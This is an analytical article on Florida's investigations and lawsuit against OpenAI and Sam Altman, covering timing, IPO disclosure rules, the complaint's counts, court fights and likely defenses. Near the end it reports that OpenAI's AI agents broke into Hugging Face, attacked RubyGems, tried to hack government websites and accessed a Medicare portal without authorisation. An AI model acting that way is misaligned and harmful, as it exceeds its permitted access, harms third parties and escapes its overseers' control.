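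Florida has not shown that it has a case on China either. The well-documented problems, distillation and Chinese misuse of ChatGPT, have little to do with how OpenAI treats consumers in Florida. A secret arrangement to share users' data would be a strong basis for a consumer protection case, but nobody has produced any sign of one.

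## The planned share sale, the stalled Florida AI bill and other inquiries

Uthmeier announced the investigation the same week that Phoenix Ikner's chats were released, which explains the timing better than OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public, the recent failure of an AI bill in Florida's House, or the election he faced seven months later. Any of those three could have given him a reason to investigate OpenAI that April, but there is no public evidence that any of them determined the date.

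### OpenAI's plan to go public

Reuters reported on April 9 that OpenAI was planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which could value the company at up to $1 trillion.

OpenAI first announced a filing on June 8, a week after Florida sued. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company said it had recently sent a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales. An S-1 describes a company's business, finances and risks to investors. The confidential procedure lets SEC staff comment on a draft before it becomes public, but the company must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while".

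By late June OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026, citing "everything happening with safety" and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", as quoted by Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

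OpenAI's planned share sale is now expected in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Financial Times account that attributed the delay to the stock market debut of Anthropic, a rival AI company. That debut can't fully explain the delay, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 sale more than six weeks before Anthropic published its S-1.

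None of these accounts gives Florida's investigation as a reason for the delay. Altman's phrase about safety could include lawsuits, but he went on to talk about alignment research and cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI's finances are a simpler explanation. Kitson reported that the company was losing billions of dollars a month and had cut the target for a private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed limited interest. It had also lowered the valuation it wanted in that round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. That is still above the $1 trillion reported in April, so Florida's actions have had no obvious effect on what OpenAI thinks it is worth.

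### What a company must tell investors

Under Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rule on disclosing legal disputes, a company that wants to sell shares must describe its "material" legal proceedings, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important. For each one, it must name the court or agency and the main parties, and state the alleged facts and what the other side wants. The text on FindLaw also covers proceedings that the company knows a government is contemplating. It excludes routine litigation, and cases that are mainly about damages if the amount is no more than 10 percent of the company's current assets.

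Investigations are harder to classify because they may come to nothing. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's guide *Disclosing a Government Investigation During a Securities Offering* (2020) explains that the mere existence of an investigation does not create a duty to disclose it. In a 2012 case about Goldman Sachs, a federal court in New York said disclosure becomes mandatory once a lawsuit is "substantially certain to occur".

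However, a company that chooses to speak about a subject must not mislead by leaving out facts. If OpenAI told investors that parents could trust ChatGPT with their teenagers, it might have to mention that a state was investigating that claim. A company selling shares must also decide whether an investigation is material to the buyers, and disclose it if so. Investors who buy in an IPO can sue over a material omission from the S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to disclose in doubtful cases.

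On April 9, OpenAI probably had no automatic duty to describe Florida's investigation in a future S-1, although it would have been odd to omit one that Uthmeier had announced on video. The June 1 lawsuit made it much easier to decide whether OpenAI had to disclose. The 10 percent exclusion would not help OpenAI much, because it is for suits that are mainly about damages, and Florida also seeks penalties and court orders. If OpenAI had $50 billion in current assets, the threshold would be $5 billion, far more than the $200 million that Florida could get by counting 20,000 children as one violation each. But investors would care far more about an order to stop developing new models than about a $200 million fine.

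Hunton Andrews Kurth also says an investigation is more likely to be material if it involves an officer or senior manager. Florida named Altman as a defendant.

OpenAI's draft was confidential when the company announced it, so investors could not see how it described Florida's investigation. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Two days later, Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic had disclosed an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the filing. Anthropic still went public, at a lower price than it had first expected, so an open consumer protection investigation doesn't have to stop an IPO. We can't tell from one sale how much of the lower price, if any, was due to the FTC inquiry.

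### How an IPO can give a state bargaining power

If an attorney general announced new claims against OpenAI the day before it planned to set its share price, OpenAI would have to update what it had told investors, and some might offer less or withdraw. If the news came after the price was set but before the sale was complete, buyers could gain a right to cancel, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth, and OpenAI might have to set a new price. The firm advises companies to postpone a sale if an investigation is likely to make their disclosures inadequate during the sale.

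When a company sells shares, a small drop in the share price can cost it more than a large fine. If OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares, a price 1 percent lower would cost it $500 million. OpenAI might therefore reasonably pay Florida $200 million to settle before the sale, even if it thought it would probably win in court. It could settle without admitting that it broke the law.

This is an inference from the disclosure rules, since the law firm's guide does not discuss how state attorneys general bargain. Florida has also shown no public sign of trying to use the IPO this way. A state has the most leverage shortly before the shares go on sale, when a delay is most expensive. Florida announced its investigation two months before OpenAI disclosed even a confidential draft, and no settlement offer has become public. An attorney general who mainly wanted a deal would have had good reason to serve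 the subpoenas quietly and wait.

The IPO gave an attorney general who wanted publicity less reason to wait, because it made OpenAI's legal troubles business news around the world. A Reuters headline about Uthmeier's video mentioned the IPO.

### Did Uthmeier time the announcement to the IPO?

No public source shows that he did. The published quotations from his video and post do not mention the share sale. Reuters reported that the investigation came "ahead of" a potential IPO, which describes the order of events, not his motives.

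The timing is weak evidence that Uthmeier was aiming at the share sale, because OpenAI was preparing for it during much of 2026. An investigation announced in March, May or July would also have come before the IPO. A group of other states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, four days after the company announced its draft S-1. If closeness to the IPO showed a motive, it would implicate those states more than Uthmeier, and there is no evidence that they were aiming at the share sale either.

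The FSU chats fit the date much better, because they were coming out in the days before the video and on the day itself. Uthmeier was also already interested in most of the other subjects he raised. He had set up his China unit in February and opened the Discord investigation in March. The IPO may have added to the appeal, but it isn't needed to explain why he acted when he did.

### The AI Bill of Rights

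Governor DeSantis had backed an "AI Bill of Rights", SB 482, which would have given consumers new protections and imposed rules on AI companies. The bill advanced in the Senate but stalled in the House. Jacksonville Today reported that the House speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI laws to the federal government. President Trump, who had issued an executive order against state AI laws, also preferred this.

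The disagreement was therefore largely among Republicans. DeSantis wanted Florida to regulate AI companies, which the speaker of the House and the president opposed. Uthmeier, who had run DeSantis's presidential campaign, sided with the governor by using the video to call for new protections for children and more power for his own office.

The appeal was well timed, because DeSantis had called a special session of the legislature in Tallahassee for late April. A mass shooting in the same city, with a chatbot apparently involved in the preparation, was a more vivid argument for regulation than a bill summary. Uthmeier does not seem to have gotten everything he wanted from the session, because in September he was again proposing new legislation on AI companies.

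One could fairly object that an attorney general should not use an investigation to campaign for a bill. The public may assume from the announcement that he has already found wrongdoing, and his post on X encouraged that assumption by stating the harms as fact. It is also less clear why he needed more power if existing law let him hold OpenAI accountable "to the fullest extent".

His defenders have a good answer to the second point, which is that he can consistently want a new law while enforcing the old one. FDUTPA lets the state punish a company for misleading or unfair conduct after the fact, while a new law could tell companies in advance what they must do, such as getting a parent's consent before a child opens an account. The House's decision to wait for Congress arguably made enforcement more urgent, because Florida's children were using chatbots in the meantime. An investigation under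 a general consumer law also did not need the speaker's permission.

### The election

Uthmeier was also a candidate, and his style makes it easy to suspect him of playing to voters. Payne called him an "aggressive culture warrior" and noted that he chose Martin Luther King Jr. Day to publicize his disapproval of "racial quota" laws. A campaign against a large California technology company over child safety carries little risk with most voters and puts a candidate on television as a protector of families.

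Uthmeier also had reasons to want favorable coverage. His Democratic opponent, the former state senator and trial attorney Jose Javier Rodriguez, promised to investigate his role in the scandal over Hope Florida, a welfare initiative associated with the governor's wife. Payne reported that a grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the center of the scandal. Payne did not connect it with Uthmeier's action against OpenAI, and nobody has produced evidence of a connection.

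The date of the announcement is very weak evidence of whether Uthmeier had electoral motives. He filed to run so soon after taking office that nearly everything he did as attorney general until November 3, 2026 came during a campaign. An investigation he opened for entirely good reasons would also have fallen in that period.

His decision to open the OpenAI inquiry with a video, instead of a detailed subpoena like the one to Discord, is better evidence. It suggests that he wanted attention quickly, but it does not show that he doubted the allegations, since politicians often publicize things they believe.

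The state's next steps count somewhat in Uthmeier's favor. A candidate who only wanted a headline could have stopped at the video, but Florida wrote an 83-page complaint and later asked for a court order against OpenAI, which commits the state to defending its claims before a judge. Both steps also brought more publicity before the election, so they don't settle whether he was only seeking publicity. The effort the state puts into the case now that he has won his four-year term will be better evidence.

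As a Republican, he also had a safer option. The president wanted states to leave AI regulation alone, and a candidate who cared only about party loyalty could have followed the House speaker.

### Who had acted before Florida

In September 2025, seven months before Uthmeier's video, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI to express deep concern about reports of how its products interacted with children, Babu reported. The two offices had unusual influence over OpenAI, which is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, because they were reviewing its plan to restructure and it needed them not to oppose it. OpenAI made safety commitments to both states before it completed the restructuring that October. This is a much clearer example than Florida's of attorneys general gaining influence from a corporate deal.

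That same month, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the order was not equivalent to Florida's investigation. But OpenAI had to answer it, and it dealt with many of the same issues as Uthmeier's concern about minors.

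Florida went further than these earlier efforts by suing. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* described Florida as the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. It is harder to say whether Florida was also the first to open a consumer protection investigation of ChatGPT, because states don't have to announce their investigations.

### Who followed

A coalition of attorneys general issued the June 12 subpoena. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that the coalition sought information on a wide range of topics. ABA Journal, citing The New York Times, reported that these included user data, advertising and the safety of minors, and that New York and Colorado were among the states leading the coalition.

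It is not publicly known whether Florida belongs to the coalition. The Associated Press wrote to a dozen attorneys general for details and received no replies (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The subpoena arrived 11 days after Florida sued, but the lawsuit may not have prompted it. States usually need time to agree on a joint list of demands, so they may well have started before the lawsuit.

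OpenAI answered the coalition in more detail than it had answered Florida in April. In the statement Condon quoted, it pointed to its age prediction and parental tools and said it did not allow advertising that targets children. By then it faced scrutiny from several states at once, which could have hurt its planned IPO.

The FTC returned to OpenAI later in 2026 with a full investigation. Walker (2026) reported on September 30, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026) reported on October 15, in *Scoop*, that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies. The demands covered safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of AI that acts autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed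 by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026).

Legally, this is the closest federal counterpart to Florida's inquiry, because FDUTPA is modeled on the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But Florida's case is mostly about what ChatGPT told people, while the FTC's interest seems to have come from incidents in which AI systems did things their makers had not intended.

California's lawsuit is even less related to Uthmeier's concerns. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's AI agents carried out the break-in during a cybersecurity test, and California alleges that the company should have foreseen such an attack because its safeguards were inadequate.

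| Date | Who acted | What they did | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California and Delaware | Wrote to OpenAI | Children's safety |
| September 2025 | FTC | Ordered seven companies to answer questions | Chatbots and children |
| April 9, 2026 | Florida | Announced a civil investigation | Uthmeier's five concerns |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida | Sued OpenAI and Altman | Safety claims and product design |
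| June 12, 2026 | Coalition of states | Subpoenaed OpenAI | User data, minors, advertising |
| October 2026 | FTC | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents and privacy |
| November 16, 2026 | California | Sued OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |

Officials from both parties took part in these actions, and several of them shared Uthmeier's concern about children, so this part of his investigation is hard to dismiss as an election stunt, even if he hoped to gain from it. None of the other inquiries is publicly known to cover China, so his concern about it lacks similar support.

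## The criminal investigation and the civil lawsuit that followed

Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21 and sued the company on June 1. The lawsuit is the main public result of the civil inquiry, but it omits two of the five concerns he raised in his April 9 video and adds three subjects he had not mentioned.

### The criminal investigation

The Office of Statewide Prosecution opened the criminal investigation after its prosecutors did an initial review of Phoenix Ikner's chats, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The civil investigation continued alongside it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, the state could charge only OpenAI or someone who worked there. Law360 reported that Uthmeier was considering criminal liability for the corporation.

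The prosecutors subpoenaed:

- all policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes, from March 1, 2024 to April 17, 2026;
- a chart of OpenAI's senior managers and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, as of March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024 and April 17, 2025;
- everything OpenAI had released publicly about the FSU shooting.

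The dates match events in the case. Ikner's released messages begin in March 2024, the last staff list is for the day of the attack, and the period for policies ends on the attack's first anniversary. Prosecutors could use these documents to work out which rules applied to his conversations and who was in charge of them. But the published list does not include OpenAI's records on Ikner's account, which would show whether a filter or an employee had flagged him.

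Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can count as a "principal" if someone commits or attempts it. A jury could convict a man of robbery for lending a friend the gun to commit it, even if he stayed at home. Florida judges also tell juries that a principal must have consciously intended that the crime be committed, so a shop that sold the same gun without suspecting anything would not be guilty.

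ChatGPT's replies about crowds and guns could count as help. Intent is much harder to prove, because no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the attack. On June 1, Uthmeier changed the comparison, saying a human in ChatGPT's place would face charges of conspiracy to commit murder, Courthouse News reported. A conspiracy charge fits no better, because it requires an agreement to commit the crime, and the published chats contain none.

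OpenAI said in April that it works continuously on its safeguards for detecting harmful intent, according to WNYC. When the Florida Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit on June 1, it said the criminal investigation was ongoing. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees since.

### The September proposal

On September 8, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies whose products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The rule his office had cited in April uses the same verbs. He would have had less need for a new rule if that one clearly covered OpenAI, so the proposal suggests that he had doubts about using existing law against a company.

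The most likely reason is intent. Espy reported that Uthmeier wanted to hold companies accountable for how they design and control their technology. A prosecutor could prove that without showing that anyone wanted a particular crime to happen.

Prosecutors may want a specific offense even where a general one might work, because it leaves a judge less to interpret, so the proposal was not an admission that the criminal investigation had failed. But they could not use a new law in the FSU shooting case, because a state can't punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

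The difficult part of drafting such a law is deciding what the company must have known. If a company were guilty whenever a chatbot's answer helped a criminal, prosecutors could charge OpenAI over an answer about a building's busiest hours. A law that required proof that someone at the company knew of a danger and ignored it would be easier to defend, but prosecutors would need the kind of internal evidence they demanded in April.

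### Defendants and counts

In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued Altman and five OpenAI companies: the nonprofit parent, the main for-profit company, and three others that run ChatGPT, own its technology or hold shares in the business. Naming all five made it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the state had sued the wrong company.

The state brought ten counts, or separate legal claims:

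| Count | Legal claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without proper warnings, testing or age checks |
| II | Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Much the same conduct, with take-it-or-leave-it terms |
| III | Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | False claims about safety, ability, testing and human qualities |
| IV | Breach of children's privacy rules (FDUTPA) | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without parental consent |
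| V | Negligence | Careless design, testing and warnings |
| VI | Gross negligence | The defendants knew of a great danger and went ahead |
| VII | Strict liability for design | ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect |
| VIII | Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of known dangers |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI falsely said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
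| X | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health and safety in Florida |

Only the first four counts rest on FDUTPA. The others come mainly from common law, the rules judges have established through their decisions. The state argues that the attorney general can bring such claims whenever the public interest requires it.

The common-law counts may let the state get around FDUTPA's exclusion of claims for injury and death, but they require it to prove more. To win damages for negligence, for example, the state must show that OpenAI's carelessness caused harm, while the deception count depends on whether OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers.

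The ten counts describe far fewer than ten separate wrongs. The state supports each of the first two with a nearly identical list of ten practices. Two items on each list are the same except that one accuses OpenAI of not requiring "adequate" age verification and the other of not requiring "any". Most of the counts include some form of failure to warn, so several would weaken if a court decided that OpenAI's warnings were sufficient.

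In the design count, the state alleges that OpenAI could have used a safer design, but the first alternative it offers is a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", which adds nothing to the accusation. The second is that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists and kept its safety teams. That may be good advice, but it concerns how to run the company rather than how to design the chatbot. The state's allegations elsewhere about age checks and human-like language would give a jury something more definite to consider.

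### What the state asked for in June

The state asked for civil penalties, damages, and a permanent order barring the practices it described. The damages it seeks include punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. It also asked that OpenAI pay the state's legal fees and investigation costs. The state alleges "severe economic costs" to Florida but gives no figure.

One request in the lawsuit concerns children's data. The complaint limits this request to children under 13, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported, although EPIC's summary referred to minors in general. An order on these terms would not protect teenagers as old as Adam Raine. The request's conditions closely follow COPPA, the federal children's privacy law.

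The requested order is broader than COPPA in one important way, because the state left out the actual-knowledge condition. To be sure of complying, OpenAI would have to find out which users were under 13, which would be hard to do without much stricter age checks.

### What became of the five grounds

| Subject | Named on April 9? | In the June complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors | Yes | Yes, throughout |
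| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes, mainly through Adam Raine |
| The FSU shooting | Yes | Yes, as an example of danger |
| CSAM | Yes | No |
| Chinese access to data and technology | Yes | No |
| Unreliable answers | No | Yes |
| Declining mental abilities | No | Yes |
| Altman's management | No | Yes, at length |

The word "Chinese" appears once in the complaint, in an account of a delusional man who asked ChatGPT about a receipt for Chinese food. The state accuses OpenAI of having "exploited children for its own advancement", but it bases this on allegations about their data and attention, and it alleges nothing about sexual images. Most likely, the state did not think by June that it had a case worth bringing on either subject. It could still be investigating both, because the lawsuit does not stop it from looking into other matters.

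Only seven of the lawsuit's 141 paragraphs of factual allegations concern the FSU shooting, although the shooting best explains the investigation's timing. The state added a second Florida case, the deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT was used to plot their murders and gave advice on disposing of bodies and changing a car's identification number. But the state does not say when ChatGPT gave this advice, so it may have come after the killings rather than during their planning.

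Of the added claims, the one about ChatGPT's unreliability arguably suits consumer law best. OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm, managing a family food business and looking after one's health, and the state complains that these advertisements don't mention that it can be wrong. This claim doesn't depend on a death or a disputed chain of causes, and it could cover far more customers than the claims about violence. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT has long displayed an on-screen notice that it can make mistakes.

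Some of the state's evidence on this point is weaker than it sounds. The state cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time, but the study covered several assistants, not just ChatGPT. It also cites research in which people who used AI were misdiagnosed as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. This finding undermines an advertisement promising better health decisions, but it does not show that AI made anyone's decisions worse.

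The claim about mental decline is weaker still. The state relies mainly on an experiment at the MIT Media Lab that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays. The state says that activity almost halved in those using AI and that 83 percent of them could not remember a passage they had just written. A person who gets help with an essay will naturally think less about it, but that does not show that they have become less able to think. To show a lasting decline, researchers would have to test the same people later without the chatbot and compare them with similar people who had never relied on one.

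### The case against Altman

Altman is a defendant in nine of the ten counts, all except the fraud count, which rests on OpenAI's marketing to parents. To make him personally liable on those nine, the state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release.

The lawsuit's most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, the model that Raine and Joshua Enneking used. The state says that in early 2024 OpenAI learned Google was about to release a new model and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's. This allegedly left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The state quotes an employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

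If the state can prove this, it will have connected a decision by Altman to a product that harmed at least one Floridian. The state has not connected that decision to the FSU shooting. It lists several people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", but Ikner is not among them, and it does not say which model he used.

Altman also allegedly told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of an upcoming model when it had not approved all of them. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but allegedly gave it only 1 or 2 percent. These claims are relevant to whether OpenAI's public commitment to safety was sincere, though parents deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT had probably never heard of that team.

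The state devotes 31 paragraphs to Altman's management, more than four times as many as to the FSU shooting, and some of them have little to do with ChatGPT. Some cover Loopt, a location-sharing company he ran until its sale in 2012, and a dispute over whether it had 500 or 50,000 daily users. That dispute has no bearing on what OpenAI told Floridians.

Of the 32 footnotes in this part of the complaint, 21 cite a New Yorker article published on April 6, 2026, three days before Uthmeier's video. The article may well be accurate, since its reporters interviewed more than a hundred people, but several of the people the state relies on are anonymous. At trial, the state would need witnesses who could testify about what they saw, or documents from the company.

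### What the footnotes suggest about the subpoenas

The complaint's 128 footnotes cite news reports, academic studies, OpenAI's web pages and posts, and complaints that the Raine, Enneking and Joshi families had already filed. None of them cites a document that OpenAI gave to Florida.

The state quotes some inside material, but it was already public. The state took diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from press coverage of Elon Musk's trial against the company, and sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, from a transcript on the internet forum LessWrong. It could have used its subpoena powers to request the underlying records from OpenAI, and if it had received them by June, it would probably have cited them.

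Some of the vaguer allegations support the same conclusion. The state alleges "on information and belief", meaning it believes this but does not claim first-hand knowledge, that OpenAI earns millions of dollars a year from users in Florida. OpenAI could have supplied the exact figure. The state also gives no details of OpenAI's internal rules on users who threaten violence, which were the first item in the criminal subpoenas. If those rules required a report to the police and nobody made one, this would be among the most damaging facts in the case.

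So the civil lawyers probably had little or nothing from OpenAI that they could use when they wrote the complaint. They may have asked for documents, but OpenAI may still have been collecting them, or may have supplied some on condition that they stay confidential. Now that the state has sued, it can demand evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions before a trial.

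A case built on public sources can still be strong. The state needs only OpenAI's advertisements to prove what the company told the public. Some of the state's best evidence of what OpenAI knew is also public. In a 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". That statement helps the state show that OpenAI knew of the danger. It also makes it harder to argue that the company concealed the danger, although few parents read technical reports.

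The state was not always careful with its public sources. For example, the study it cited on teenagers' attachment to AI concerned users of Character.AI, which is not an OpenAI product, according to an AFP report on NDTV. Reporters found such problems easily, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably will too.

### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the lawsuit from state court to federal court. A defendant can do this if the case raises a question of federal law, and OpenAI argued that this one did because the state relied on COPPA. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

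On July 10, Florida asked Cannon to send the suit back to state court, citing its complaint's disclaimer of any federal claim. It also asked for its legal costs, arguing that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for moving the case to federal court. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" in the same motion, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

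Florida had probably learned this caution from an earlier case against Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reported that a judge held that a federal court in Florida had no jurisdiction over the state's COPPA case, because such suits generally belong where the defendant is located. The state would have had to refile somewhere like Northern California. OpenAI is based there too, so a direct COPPA claim could have led to the same result.

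Florida won its argument to return the suit to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The federal court held that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under that rare doctrine, a federal law takes over a subject so fully that courts treat state claims about it as federal ones.

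The decision settled which court would hear the case but not whether OpenAI had broken any law. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA blocks some of Florida's claims. The dispute took up at least two months of the summer, and several new incidents involving OpenAI during that time gave the state more grounds for complaint.

### The request for a temporary injunction

On September 28 Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrict OpenAI while the lawsuit continues. Stan reported that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

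- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- making ChatGPT seem human, for example by having it write in the first person;
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep people engaged.

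The last four requests follow fairly directly from the June complaint, but the first two go well beyond it. In June the state did not specifically ask for a halt to model development, and its main request about children was for parental consent and other privacy protections for those under 13. That request would let a 12-year-old use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, while the September request would bar even a 17-year-old from using it. The state presumably added the data request in case it did not get the ban, since a working ban would leave OpenAI with no data to collect from Florida children under 13.

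The state also relied on new evidence that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, attacked the coding service RubyGems, tried to hack US government websites and gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that in some cases OpenAI did not know what its systems were doing.

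In June the state had only quoted Altman's 2023 remark that an AI able to hack into computer systems was a reason to be nervous. By September it could cite actual break-ins. The break-ins are strong evidence for Uthmeier's claim, which Walker and Lotz reported, that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence of a consumer violation. The direct victims were other organizations and governments, not Floridians who had relied on an advertisement for ChatGPT. The state's best link to consumers is OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is harder to believe of a company that does not always know what its agents are doing. But the break-ins have almost no bearing on whether a 16-year-old should use ChatGPT for homework, so the state needs its earlier evidence about teenagers to support that part of the order.

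The state also argued in the motion that the defendants had publicly endorsed such limits. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it wrote, referring to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so he could not follow the Sirens. Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

This argument is clever but only partly convincing. A company can sincerely want every AI developer to slow down and still oppose an order that applies to it alone, because its rivals would carry on. Florida cited a report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet asked for an order against only OpenAI. Still, Altman's remarks make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that there is no danger that justifies slowing down.

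The halt on new models would also be difficult to put into practice. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the condition for lifting it as "third-party guardrails", while *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) refers to additional safety measures. A judge would have to decide who sets these guardrails and how OpenAI could prove it had met them. Otherwise, a temporary order could stop the company's main work for as long as the lawsuit lasts, which could easily be years.

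A ban on minors would be simpler to write but not simpler to enforce. OpenAI would have to identify which users are under 18 and in Florida. Its age prediction system will miss some teenagers, and a strict identity check would require adults to give more personal data to a company that the state accuses of already collecting too much.

The state court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

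## Legal obstacles to the state's civil claims

No court appears to have decided whether any of Florida's ten counts is legally sound. OpenAI has publicly argued only one of the following defenses against the state, the one concerning federal children's privacy law. It has raised the others in suits by families and survivors, and will probably make similar arguments against Florida.

| Defense | Where OpenAI has raised it | What it threatens in Florida's suit |
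|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | The Raine family's suit | Claims about ChatGPT's replies |
| First Amendment | Apparently in Joshi's suit | Claims about replies, and the request to stop ChatGPT writing as "I" |
| ChatGPT is not a product | Three suits over the FSU shooting | The two strict liability counts |
| The user caused the harm | The same three suits | Damages for deaths and injuries |
| Federal law overrides state law | Florida's own suit, over COPPA | The children's privacy count |

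The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against another company. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its founders and Google in federal court in Orlando after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused the death.

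### Objections to a subpoena

Most of these defenses would not have helped OpenAI in April. The attorney general needed only a reason to believe that someone had violated FDUTPA, and a judge can enforce a subpoena without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused a death.

Google challenged a subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general in a consumer protection investigation. A federal judge blocked the subpoena, partly on Section 230 and First Amendment grounds. An appeals court lifted the block in 2016, in *Google v. Hood*, because the state could enforce the subpoena only by going to court, where Google could raise its objections. The decision does not bind Florida's courts, but Florida's attorney general also needs a court order to enforce a subpoena under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

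Some objections work at the subpoena stage, including the usual ones about scope and legal privilege. If the state had asked for users' conversations, OpenAI might have cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when a provider can give the government the contents of customers' messages. It is unsettled whether the law covers chats with a bot.

A company can also argue that an investigation is retaliation for its speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order against a Texas investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because Texas had probably opened it in response to the group's reporting. OpenAI would find retaliation hard to show, since the FSU chats gave Uthmeier an obvious reason to investigate, unrelated to the company's opinions.

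Altman, who lives in California, has more reason than OpenAI to object to the Florida courts' authority, whether over a subpoena or in a lawsuit. According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway kept Character Technologies' two founders in the Garcia case because the company might have been their "alter ego", meaning that it was not really separate from them. Florida argues instead that Altman personally directed the conduct that harmed Floridians. To show this, it will need evidence of his decisions, and the most useful allegations it has published are those about GPT-4o's rushed launch.

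### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue whoever wrote it but normally not Facebook. The law also blocks inconsistent state-law claims, and it has no general exception for suits by attorneys general.

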